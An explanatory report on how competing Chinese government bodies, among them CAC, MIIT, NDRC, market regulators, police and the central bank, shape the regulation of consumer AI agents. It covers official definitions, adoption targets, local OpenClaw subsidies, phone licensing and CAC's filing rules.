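# How competing Chinese agencies shape the regulation of consumer AI agents

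## What is a consumer AI agent, and which parts of the Chinese state have a say over it?

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that an individual uses to plan and carry out tasks with tools, apps or accounts. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about train times, an agent can also buy the ticket. Agents run on phones and computers, and they spread quickly in China in early 2026, helped by OpenClaw, an open-source program that can control a user's computer.

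The Chinese government wants people to use AI agents. The State Council, China's cabinet, launched a programme called AI Plus with *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), which set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chinese officials also treat agents as a security problem. No single ministry is in charge of them, so the rules come out of dealings between bodies that want different things.

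### An assistant that shops

Suppose a user tells a phone assistant to find the cheapest rice cooker with decent reviews, order it and pay. The assistant turns the speech into a plan, usually with a large language model on a remote server. It opens several shopping apps and reads prices and reviews off the screen. It picks a seller, fills in the saved home address and submits the order. Then it opens a payment app such as Alipay or WeChat Pay and asks the user to confirm, unless the user has allowed it to pay without asking.

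ByteDance, the company behind Douyin and TikTok, already sells something close to this. The consumer version of its Doubao phone assistant came out in September 2026. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) describes a user asking for a car to the office, after which the assistant confirms the address, selects a type of vehicle and starts the order. A beta function works across several apps, using supported tools and simulated taps, in which the software presses on-screen buttons as a finger would. Unlike an interface built for agents, simulated taps don't need the cooperation of the app's owner.

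China has had an official definition of an agent since 8 May 2026. It opens the Implementation Opinions, a joint policy on agents written by three bodies: the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and generative AI; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner; and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The policy defines agents, in the translation by the newsletter Sinocism, as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The shopping assistant has all five: it reads the screen, remembers the address, chooses a seller, talks to the user and places the order. In Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official listed phone assistants first among the typical products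 and named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as the risks.

The definition covers factory software as well as phones. It sets no minimum level of autonomy, so an assistant seems to qualify whether it asks permission at every step or never asks.

### One word for two products

The Chinese word in the definition is *zhinengti* (智能体), literally "intelligent body" or "intelligent entity". DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, sorted Chinese terms for agents into two groups. One group uses *daili* (代理), a proxy who acts on someone's behalf. The other, which includes *zhinengti*, stresses the system's independence. Usage was still loose in 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT that tests products and drafts standards, used words from both groups and sometimes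 added the English "agent" to clarify its meaning.

Chinese chat apps, meanwhile, had given *zhinengti* another meaning, often a persona that a user builds by giving a chatbot a name, a character and some instructions. A Doubao user can make a *zhinengti* that talks like a strict English teacher or a fictional boyfriend. These personas mainly chat, but Doubao also offers a phone assistant that orders cars, which is a *zhinengti* in the official sense. English reports that always translate the word as "agent" make the two look like one product under one policy.

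Agents and custom chatbot characters fall under different rules. Custom chatbot characters are covered by measures on human-like AI that five bodies issued on 10 April 2026 and that took effect on 15 July. According to the translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, the measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that services without such interaction, such as automated customer service, are not covered. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* also treats agents and human-like AI as separate regulatory developments, with concerns about stolen credentials and hijacked software for agents and about emotional dependence for companions.

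A service's function determines which regime applies, whatever its maker calls it. Some products could fall under both, such as a shopping assistant that also remembers the user's troubles and offers comfort every evening, or a companion character with access to a payment app. The double meaning of "agent" also affects the AI Plus target. A count of agent users that included everyone with a chatbot character would pass 70 percent much sooner than a count of people whose phones place orders for them.

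### Seven bodies with a claim on one purchase

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of AI governance in Beijing and Washington, identifies the main Chinese agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) handles online information, algorithms and data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handles planning and infrastructure. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the intelligence service, share security work. A shopping assistant also falls under the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition and consumer law, and the People's Bank of China, the central bank, which supervises payments.

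| Body | Mandate | What it would look at in the purchase | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Online content, algorithms, data, generative AI | Whether the assistant's model has a filing; what the assistant reads from the screen and sends to a server | Filing, in practice a condition of launch for public generative AI services |
| MIIT | Telecoms, devices, software, industrial policy | Whether the phone and its preinstalled agent passed testing; whether the shopping app's developer agreed to agent access | Network access licence for the phone |
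| NDRC | Economic planning and investment | Nothing in a single order; how widely people use such assistants and who owns the companies | Plans and targets, project approval, review of foreign investment |
| SAMR | Competition, pricing, consumer protection | Whether the price comparison is honest; whether a platform shuts out a rival's assistant unfairly | Antitrust and consumer protection fines |
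| MPS | Crime and network security | Whether a fraudster hijacked the assistant or the account | Criminal investigation; network security inspections |
| MSS | Espionage and state secrets | Whether an official's phone exposes sensitive data to foreigners | Counter-espionage investigation; public warnings |
| People's Bank of China | Payments and financial stability | Whether the user authorised the payment | Licences for payment companies |

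These powers differ most in timing. CAC and MIIT can hold a product back before anyone buys it. Asia Society calls CAC's filing system the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services. The older filing duty for algorithms is narrower. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, by the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), explains that it applies to providers whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion or mobilise people. A rice cooker does not fit that test well, though the model behind the assistant may still need a filing as a generative AI service.

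MIIT regulates consumer agents through phone licensing. No phone may go on sale in China without a network access licence, and in 2026 MIIT began licensing phones built around agents. The NaviX Ultra, a Nubia phone with Doubao's assistant, got its approval on 1 September according to TechNode's *Nubia’s Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026), or in late August according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access* (2026). Yicai Global adds that four more phones, three of them from Honor, got theirs on 29 September. MIIT published its notice on agent phones only on 6 November, after it had approved at least five. The notice covers phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents, according to Zhou's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026).

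SAMR, the police and state security mostly act after something has gone wrong. The central bank falls between them and the agencies that act beforehand. An assistant that only presses the pay button holds no customer money, so its maker probably doesn't need a payment licence. The central bank would regulate it indirectly, through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which do need one.

NDRC has no obvious role in the purchase, but it has a large influence on whether the product exists. It also houses the office that reviews foreign investment on security grounds. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that this office blocked the foreign takeover of Manus, a maker of general-purpose agents, about two weeks before the Implementation Opinions came out, and ordered the parties to unwind it.

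### From advisory to law

A Chinese agency that objects to something about the shopping assistant can respond with anything from a web post to a draft statute. Only about the stronger half of these instruments carry a legal right to punish.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Penalties it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Emergency response bodies such as CNCERT/CC, and MIIT's vulnerability database | Warnings about OpenClaw in spring 2026 | None |
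| Voluntary standard | TC260 (the cybersecurity standards committee), CAICT and others | CAICT's 2025 standard on building agents | None |
| Policy opinion or notice | One or more ministries | Implementation Opinions, May 2026 | None |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and bodies of similar standing, often jointly | Measures on human-like AI, April 2026 | Warnings, public criticism, limited fines |
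| State Council regulation | The cabinet | Regulation on non-bank payment companies, in force since 2024 | All kinds except detention |
| Law | The National People's Congress or its standing committee | Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | All kinds, including detention |

The last column follows from the Administrative Penalty Law, which allows only laws, regulations and formal rules to create penalties. Where no higher legislation exists, the State Council generally caps fines in a ministry's departmental rules at 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), a trivial sum for a company like ByteDance. A serious violation of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. CAC therefore has good reason to tie its rules to statutes, and the first article of the measures on human-like AI cites the cybersecurity, data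 security and personal information laws.

Companies still have reasons to take the lower rungs seriously. One is that existing law already covers much of what an agent does. DigiChina notes that an agent containing a recommendation algorithm or generative AI is already subject to the rules on that technology, whether or not there is a rule about agents. If the shopping assistant copies a user's private messages to a server without consent, the company has broken the personal information law, which carries penalties even though the advisory that warned about such leaks did not.

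The other reason is that an agency can tie a document with little legal force to a licence that companies need. MIIT's November notice sits on the third rung and cannot create a fine, but it can change what a phone maker must do to get a licence. According to National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), network access testing for phones with preinstalled agents must now include agent compatibility checks and an assessment of fraud risk, and manufacturers must report major changes and have the device tested again. Under the notice, agents on these devices should also carry a unique identity code modelled on a series of national standards for how agents connect. The series has seven standards, released in the first half of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a reprint from People's Daily Online. A phone company waiting for a licence for a new model is unlikely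 to argue that "should" makes the code optional.

Industry pacts have less force. On 4 November 2026, at a state-backed internet conference in Wuzhen, CAICT and 19 other founding organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched a self-discipline convention on agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which range from security defences and user protection to faster deployment in manufacturing. A signatory that ignores the pact breaks no law. But the pact shows companies what CAICT, MIIT's own institute, considers good behaviour, and CAICT also helps write the standards.

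Lu Xu, a specialist in Chinese law at Lancaster University, told the magazine Domino Theory that policy tends to develop from the "bottom up". Ministries respond first with measures they can easily change, the State Council may follow with a regulation, and a law comes last, if at all. After ChatGPT appeared, CAC issued interim measures on generative AI within months. In the same article, Alfred Wu of the National University of Singapore said he expected agents to get a ministerial-level regulation at some point.

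A comprehensive national AI law is taking longer than many observers expected. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) thought that China would probably release one in the coming years. In spring 2026, the policy analyst Qiheng Chen told Domino Theory that he did not expect one for several years, partly because Beijing wants to see how competition with the United States turns out. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to China Policy, but that is still far from a bill. For now, ministries write the rules for agents.

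### Why the mandates overlap

Chinese ministries divide regulation by subject, with one responsible for devices, another for content, and others for markets, money and crime. An agent that shops touches all of these areas in under a minute. Some overlap would occur in any country, and Asia Society finds that American regulation is scattered as well. The overlap in China has a literature of its own.

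The standard account of divided authority in the Chinese state goes back to Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, two American political scientists who studied how China made decisions about oil, coal and the Three Gorges dam. *Policy Making in China* (1988) argued that authority below the very top was split among many bodies. Rank is a large part of the reason. Ministries have the same rank as one another and as provinces, and a body cannot give binding orders to its equal. A ministry that wants something done has to win the others over or persuade someone senior to all of them to step in. Policy therefore moves by bargaining, often stalls, and ends up reflecting compromises with everyone whose consent it needed. This system became known as "fragmented authoritarianism", in which one party rules without competitors but many offices hold a partial veto.

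Andrew Mertha revised the account in a 2009 article, *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*. He had studied fights over hydropower dams and found people in the bargaining whom the older model left out, such as journalists, activists and officials from agencies on the losing side. They succeeded when they framed an issue in a way that some part of the state could take up as its own. People with no formal role in drafting have also shaped Chinese AI rules. Sheehan traces protections for delivery workers in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms to academics and journalists who had documented working conditions. Tencent introduced the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", and the term ended up in the title of the regulation on such content.

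Chinese ministries ordinarily settle disputes by issuing rules jointly. Under the Legislation Law, a matter within the powers of two or more departments requires either a State Council regulation or a joint rule, and the State Council decides if two departmental rules conflict. Joint issuance is therefore partly a legal requirement, but the signatures also show which agencies had a strong enough claim to take part. In Sheehan's table of early AI documents, the signatories change with the subject. Nine bodies signed the 2021 guidelines on algorithms. CAC, MIIT, MPS and SAMR signed the rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover price discrimination, but SAMR did not sign the deep synthesis rules, which are mostly about fake content.

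The agency listed first on a joint policy document is the one in charge. CAC is first on the Implementation Opinions, according to the official announcement carried in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). A separate plan for AI in manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, lists MIIT first and the cyberspace authorities second. Agents feature heavily in both documents. It also matters that SAMR, the police and the central bank did not sign the May policy on agents, since a shopping assistant can hardly do its job without raising issues of pricing, fraud and payments.

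A regulation can also gain signatories between draft and final text. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) alone published the draft measures on human-like AI, *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025). Four months later, five bodies issued the final version, which narrowed the scope from "emotional interaction" to continuing emotional interaction. Bargaining between agencies could explain these changes, but so could public comments, and the published texts don't show which it was.

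Disputes that ministries cannot settle go up to commissions of the Communist Party, such as the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees CAC. Asia Society traces the lines of authority further, to individual leaders. Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, holds positions on that commission and on the national security commission. NDRC formally falls within the portfolio of Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing has influence over industry through MIIT. A dispute between CAC and MIIT about the shopping assistant would go up through different patrons, and the first person clearly senior to all of them is Xi Jinping. Very few disputes about phone software can get that far, and most will end in a compromise text or with no public statement.

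### Has Xi Jinping ended the bargaining?

The main objection to this account is that it describes an older China. Lieberthal and Oksenberg studied the 1980s, when leaders were deliberately handing power downward. Xi has spent more than a decade pulling it back. In 2018 the Party turned several of its coordinating groups, including the one for cyberspace, into permanent commissions with more authority over ministries. Anti-corruption drives have made resistance dangerous for individual officials, and "top-level design", meaning policy planned from the centre, became a slogan. On this view, ministries no longer negotiate much but compete to guess what the leader wants and deliver it, so a list of co-signers is evidence of their obedience.

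Final decisions are concentrated at the top, especially on issues Xi cares about personally, but the agencies underneath remain separate. Asia Society describes Chinese AI governance as "fragmented by design", with agencies that advance overlapping agendas while checking one another. It argues that this pattern has grown stronger since the 20th Party Congress in 2022, because Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders and has not put AI under a single chain of command. On this account, Xi maintains the fragmentation because it prevents any subordinate from controlling the issue, whereas in the 1980s it was mostly a by-product of decentralisation and a nuisance to the leadership. The claim is inferred from who holds which post, and outsiders have no minutes of the meetings to show how much real argument takes place in them.

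For consumer agents, the reply looks stronger than the objection. Centralisation settles disputes when the centre has stated a single preference, but on agents it has stated two that can conflict. In the May Sinocism text, the CAC official cites both Xi's demand that AI be safe, reliable and controllable and the State Council's target of 70 percent adoption. CAC can quote Xi when it wants to slow the shopping assistant down, MIIT and NDRC can quote the State Council when they want it on more phones, and all three would be following orders.

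## What do the industry and planning ministries want from agents, and what powers do they have?

Both ministries want agents to spread, for somewhat different reasons. NDRC, the economic planner, wants growth. When the State Council launched AI Plus in August 2025, NDRC argued the programme would raise demand, speed up the shift to new sources of growth and draw in foreign investment, according to the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. It also named some obstacles: people disagreed about what AI was good for, suppliers and buyers had trouble finding each other, and projects stalled on the "last mile" before real use. Safety was not among the obstacles cnyes listed.

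MIIT is responsible for manufacturers. Its plan for AI in manufacturing, which CSET translated, sets a target of 1,000 high-level industrial agents by 2027. The plan also supports phones, computers and tablets with built-in AI, as well as app stores for agents.

Consumer agents are a minor part of both programmes. The AI Plus document covers them mainly under consumption, where it supports "new service entry points such as intelligent assistants". But a phone agent that orders dinner serves both ministries' goals, since a Chinese company sells the phone and the user spends money.

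### What would 70 percent count?

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the English version of the AI Plus document, does not define what the 70 percent target for new-generation smart terminals and agents measures. It could be a share of people, households, companies or devices in use. In the Chinese original, "agents" is followed by the character *deng* (等, "and so on") and the word "applications", which the translation leaves out, so other products could count too.

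The target requires very little on its widest reading. The document's examples of new-generation terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables, so someone who owns a smart watch but has never used an agent might count towards it.

Reaching 70 percent by the end of 2027 looks harder when measured by the share of companies that use agents. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) cites a survey by the Chinese research organisation Shaqiu, which found that 17.3 percent of Chinese companies used agents at the end of 2024 and 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. The share rose 23 points in about a year and a half and would need to rise another 30 in roughly the same time, so adoption would have to speed up by nearly a third. Even then, "using agents" can mean very little. Xinhua also cites a global KPMG survey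 in which 88 percent of organisations were building agents into their systems but only 24 percent reported a return on investment across multiple uses.

For consumer agents, the important question is whether an AI phone counts toward the target by itself. If it does, phone makers can meet much of the target by installing an assistant on every new model, and MIIT licenses the phones. OpenClaw would add little by comparison. *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a count of 85,000 active copies in China in mid-March 2026, at the height of the craze.

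### How a target becomes somebody's job

The State Council addressed AI Plus to every provincial government and ministry and made NDRC the coordinator. The recipients then write their own plans, such as MIIT's manufacturing plan, which came four months later.

Chongqing, a province-level city in the southwest, went further than Beijing had asked. Chongqing's AI Plus action plan (2025) set targets of more than 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the country, and more than 80 percent by 2027. For 2030, Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) only repeats the national target of 90 percent. A city risks little by promising to beat the national target while nobody has settled how to measure it, and a city that only matches the target looks ordinary.

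The central ministries also suggest how local governments might spend their money. In its manufacturing plan, MIIT encouraged them to hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what companies pay for computing power and calls to AI models. The ministries' provincial counterparts carry on this work. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026) lists the provincial planning commission, industry department and data administration as issuers. An OPC, or "one-person company", is a business whose single founder uses AI tools instead of staff.

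Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, sees the May 2026 Implementation Opinions as a push towards the 70 percent target in the middle year of the target period, according to China Policy's summary of Wang's comments. Wang thinks they are aimed mainly at governments, public institutions, state-owned companies and large platforms, which now have rules for running pilots and rollouts. An official who was nervous about approving an agent project can now cite a national document in support.

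### Paying people to raise lobsters

Local governments proposed funding before there was a national policy. On 7 March 2026 Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei has its headquarters, published a draft support package for OpenClaw and one-person companies. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) calls it the "Lobster 10", after OpenClaw's logo and the package's ten measures. Two days later the high-tech zone in Wuxi, a manufacturing city near Shanghai, followed with twelve measures of its own.

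Press accounts of the amounts conflict. The Longgang column below comes from the Longgang District government's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）* (2026). The Wuxi column follows the item-by-item list in Xinhua's *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”* (2026). A million yuan is about $145,000.

| Purpose | Longgang draft | Wuxi high-tech zone draft |
|---|---|---|
| Free OpenClaw installation services | Some subsidy for platforms that offer them, no amount given | Full cost, up to 1m yuan |
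| Computing power | Three months free for new companies in approved one-person-company communities | Actual cost, up to 300,000 yuan a year |
| Data | Half the cost of services such as cleaning and labelling | Up to 500,000 yuan for labelling, 100,000 for purchases |
| Buying or building agent systems | Up to 40% of the cost, at most 2m yuan a year per company | 20% of purchases in selected showcase projects, up to 2m yuan |
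| Technical work | Up to 2m yuan for key code, skill packages or robotics applications | Up to 5m yuan for key technologies such as robots and smart inspection |
| Showcase projects | 30% of the cost up to 1m yuan; leading "scenarios" up to 50%, at most 4m yuan | See the purchases row |
| Offices | Reduced cost for up to 18 months | Rent-free for up to three years |
| Equity investment | Up to 10m yuan | None listed |

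Some press coverage attaches large figures to the wrong item. *China's OpenClaw craze* (Fang, 2026) describes up to 4 million yuan in Longgang and 5 million in Wuxi as "compute subsidies". Longgang's 4 million is the ceiling for leading application projects and, separately, for operators of approved communities. Wuxi's 5 million is for technical breakthroughs, as *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) also reports. Wuxi offers less than a tenth of that for computing power. Founders would give up shares in return for Longgang's 10 million, so it is not a grant.

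Every figure in the table is also a maximum, and comes from a draft. Longgang has not filled in the month or day the draft would take effect. Its past practice suggests that companies may get less than the maximum. Under the rules of Longgang's existing AI fund, the district cuts all awards proportionally if claims exceed the budget. When companies asked for higher ceilings in that fund in 2026, the district government refused, citing fiscal sustainability and fairness to other projects.

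Ordinary users get little of this money directly. Longgang would support free installation and pay 30 percent of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device that comes ready to run the agent. Nearly everything else goes to companies, founders and office park operators.

Other places soon followed. Longhua, another Shenzhen district, published its own draft on 10 March, offering up to 20 million yuan for key projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). That was twice the highest figure in Longgang's draft of three days earlier. The high-tech zone in Hefei, an inland city, offered up to 10 million yuan in compute vouchers alone, according to a comparison of local policies by China Securities Journal (2026). A district of Hangzhou set up a 50-million-yuan fund. By April, the Beijing municipal government's *关于北京城市副中心支持数智创新OPC创新发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*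 had proposed vouchers for one-person companies with much lower ceilings of 500,000 yuan a year for computing power and 300,000 for models.

Longgang continued its handouts in September, when it gave local companies an agent of their own and announced 100 billion free tokens, the units in which AI models process text and providers charge for it. Yan's *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系* (2026) quotes a manager at the district's data company who valued the maximum allowance of a billion tokens per company at about 10,000 yuan. At that price, the 100 billion tokens are worth about a million yuan, and they would run out after 100 companies had taken the maximum. The manager said the district hoped every company would have such an agent.

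### Why local governments outbid each other

Local governments are competing for companies, and one-person companies are especially easy to lure from elsewhere because, unlike a car plant, they can move within a month. This explains some of the more unusual offers. Longgang's draft includes two months of free accommodation, and Changshu, a small city near Shanghai, would subsidise high-speed rail tickets for commuters. Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) describes the contest as a bid for developers and start-ups.

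Officials also have career reasons to support new technology. Longgang has a scheme that requires public investment projects to look for places to use it. The scheme isn't specific to agents, though 131 of the projects involve AI. Zhou's *从“建项目”到“育场景”* (2026) reports that the district treats officials' record on innovation as an important reference in promotion decisions. Its technology bureau has also worked with the local discipline inspectors and auditors on a list of circumstances in which officials aren't blamed for failed experiments. On 20 October 2026 NDRC named the scheme a national model case, which helps district leaders seeking a better post.

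Researchers disagree about how far results like these decide careers in China. *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, found that provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to win promotion. *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), by Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu, found that factional ties helped officials rise in rank within the Party's Central Committee, but growth did not. Neither study covers district officials or subsidies for software. But officials have reason to compete as long as they believe a visible success may help their careers, and Longgang has put that belief in writing.

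Any harm falls mostly on other people. If a badly configured agent leaks someone's bank details, the victim may live far from the district that paid for the installation. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that Longgang announced its subsidy package when regulators were already warning about OpenClaw's access to personal data. MIIT's own vulnerability database was among those that issued advisories.

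Local governments gave the risk some attention. Wuxi's draft would require cloud platforms that offer OpenClaw to give it the fewest permissions it needs and keep it out of directories with sensitive data. It would also require certification that OpenClaw works with domestic technology. Wuxi presents this as protection against supply-chain risk, but it also helps Chinese suppliers. Another clause would pay 500,000 yuan to companies whose specialised industrial models pass a national filing. That is probably CAC's filing, in which case the zone would be paying companies for passing the regulator's review. Wuxi's safeguards are conditions of a support scheme, however, so the obvious sanction is losing the support.

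### Tests, pacts and ethics reviews

MIIT's tools for steering agents are mostly non-binding. CAICT, its research institute, has run "trusted AI" evaluations for years, and CFR reports that it started a standards initiative for agents after the OpenClaw craze. In the evaluations, companies voluntarily submit products, CAICT checks them against standards it drew up with industry, and products that pass get a certificate. A company that fails, or stops meeting the standard after passing, has broken no law.

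The certificate can still matter to a seller, because a state-owned bank buying an agent has no easy way to judge one and can ask bidders for CAICT's certificate. It probably has almost no effect on a consumer choosing a phone assistant.

In July 2026 the Internet Society of China, an industry association that MIIT supervises, released a pact on how agents collect, process and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports that 31 companies signed, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine. The pact is a promise that binds only the signatories and relies on their concern for their reputations. TechNode mentions no penalty for breaking it. CAC leads enforcement of the Personal Information Protection Law, so an association supervised by MIIT was setting voluntary standards in an area that CAC polices.

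The November self-discipline convention has a slightly clearer mechanism. Its 20 founders agreed to accept oversight from industry associations and the public, according to ChinaTechNews. Such oversight can embarrass a company, and it gives officials something to quote in a private meeting. Since CAICT led the drafting, the founders and their overseers also know each other well.

The ethics review measures, which MIIT issued with nine other bodies in April 2026, are more like a rule. Companies, universities and research institutes whose AI research and development carries ethical risks must put the work through a review, normally by their own committee. The measures build on general science ethics rules that the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued in 2023. Those rules require a second review by outside experts for some projects, including highly autonomous decision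 systems in settings with risks to safety or health.

An agent that controls medical equipment would fit that description, but a shopping agent probably would not. The review also looks at research and development, whereas many failures of consumer agents appear later, when users connect the finished product to an email account and a payment app. An organisation that skips the review may have to stop the project, but the authorities have to rely on other laws, such as those on data and network security, to impose heavier punishment. For most makers of consumer agents, the measures mean setting up a committee, doing some paperwork and having a reason to write down the risks.

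### When the promoters tighten

MIIT's record on cars complicates the impression that the two ministries mainly promote agents and have few reservations. The ministry had spent years promoting intelligent vehicles, and by early 2025 Chinese carmakers were advertising "smart driving" on cheap models. On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province seconds after its driver took over from the assisted-driving system, and three university students died.

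MIIT called in the carmakers less than three weeks later, on 16 April. Reuters, which saw a transcript of the meeting, reported that the ministry told nearly 60 industry representatives to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. It also barred them from testing and improving these systems through remote updates to customers' cars without approval. In September 2025, MIIT published a draft mandatory safety standard for driver assistance systems.

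The crash sped up a change that had already begun. A month earlier, in February 2025, MIIT and SAMR, the market regulator, had issued a joint notice tightening controls on software updates for intelligent cars. MIIT restricted what companies could claim for weaker driver-assistance systems, then licensed stronger systems under conditions. In December 2025 it approved the first two car models in China with conditional self-driving, in which the car drives itself on certain roads and the driver must be ready to take over. Tighter rules can help promote the technology, because people who distrust driver assistance won't buy it.

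MIIT's November 2026 notice on agent phones follows the same logic by requiring a new test after major changes. How much further the comparison with cars goes is less certain. Three deaths on a motorway are public, and investigators can examine the car's data. A wrong purchase or a stolen password harms people one at a time, and many victims won't know that the agent caused it. MIIT also controls which cars and phones may go on sale, but it has no such control over open-source software that people download themselves. MIIT could therefore probably treat a phone agent as it treated the SU7, but for a program like OpenClaw it would have to act through cloud companies and phone makers or leave the matter to CAC and the police.

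NDRC intervened more bluntly in the sale of Manus, a company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. The American company Meta announced that December that it would buy Manus. China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine the deal, and NDRC's foreign investment review office stopped it that spring.

That decision rests on security review measures in force since 2021, which let the office prohibit an investment or order the investor to sell the shares and restore the situation before the investment. Under the Foreign Investment Law, the office's decision is final. The measures cover investments that would give a foreign investor control of a company in a sensitive sector, including important information technology and internet services. They may still apply to a company that has moved its headquarters abroad if it has people, technology or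 assets in China.

China Policy took the Manus decision as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as a strategically sensitive industry. That fits NDRC's role as a promoter of the industry, since a government that wants national champions has reason to stop a rival power from buying one. But the decision also shows that NDRC will risk discouraging foreign investment for the sake of security, even though it had advertised AI Plus as a way to attract that investment. Founders who hoped to sell to an American company have now seen that such a sale can be blocked. The security concern here is who owns the technology. The review office can keep an agent company out of foreign hands, but it has no say over what the agent does with a user's messages or money.

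## What does the cyberspace regulator want, and how much of its drafts survives other agencies?

CAC is the main regulator of what an agent does with a user's messages. Its core job is to control what people in China read and post online. Sheehan calls information control the overriding goal of the country's first AI rules, with political and social stability following from it. The Party turned its attention to algorithms in 2017 because software was choosing the stories in ByteDance's news apps. The resulting dispute led to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

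CAC also polices personal data and reviews internet companies on national security grounds, as it did with the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021. More recently it has taken on social harms. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* finds CAC especially responsive to public anger, because its censorship work involves watching what people complain about online. The December 2025 draft on human-like AI targets addiction and psychological harm, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) regards as a significant expansion beyond content control. In spring 2026 CAC also published draft rules on digital avatars.

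CAC wrote most of its AI rules with products other than agents in mind. An agent that orders a rice cooker, for example, doesn't publish anything or form a bond with anyone. Zhao notes that the earlier rules gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

### What CAC can already require of an agent

The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to file the algorithms behind services that can shape public opinion. Xie, Ren and Zhou list five types of algorithm that the rules cover: those that generate content, push personalised items, rank, search and filter, and schedule or make decisions. A shopping agent does several of these things, but its provider probably doesn't have to file, because comparing products does little to shape public opinion.

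Companies that file must describe how they trained the algorithm and on what data, and assess its security themselves. Some have had to file more than five times for a single app, once for each algorithm, according to Sheehan. At early meetings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to metaphors.

Generative AI registration covers agents more reliably because it applies to the model behind them. A company that offers its own model to the public normally has to file it. An app that uses another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration with CAC's provincial office. The review concentrates on training data and whether the model gives acceptable answers to sensitive questions, so a phone assistant could pass without anyone checking whether it asks the user before making a payment.

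Labelling rules cover content an agent generates, such as a product review it posts for its user, but not actions such as pressing "buy". The deep synthesis rules have required labels on synthetic media since January 2023, and since September 2025 providers have had to mark AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the method. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, expected that makers of human-like AI would also have to use it.

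CAC can also stop an app from reaching users. The rules on human-like AI require app stores to check whether such apps have completed their safety assessments and filings, and to reject or remove those that break the rules. This power does little against OpenClaw, which people can install from its source code or run through a cloud company.

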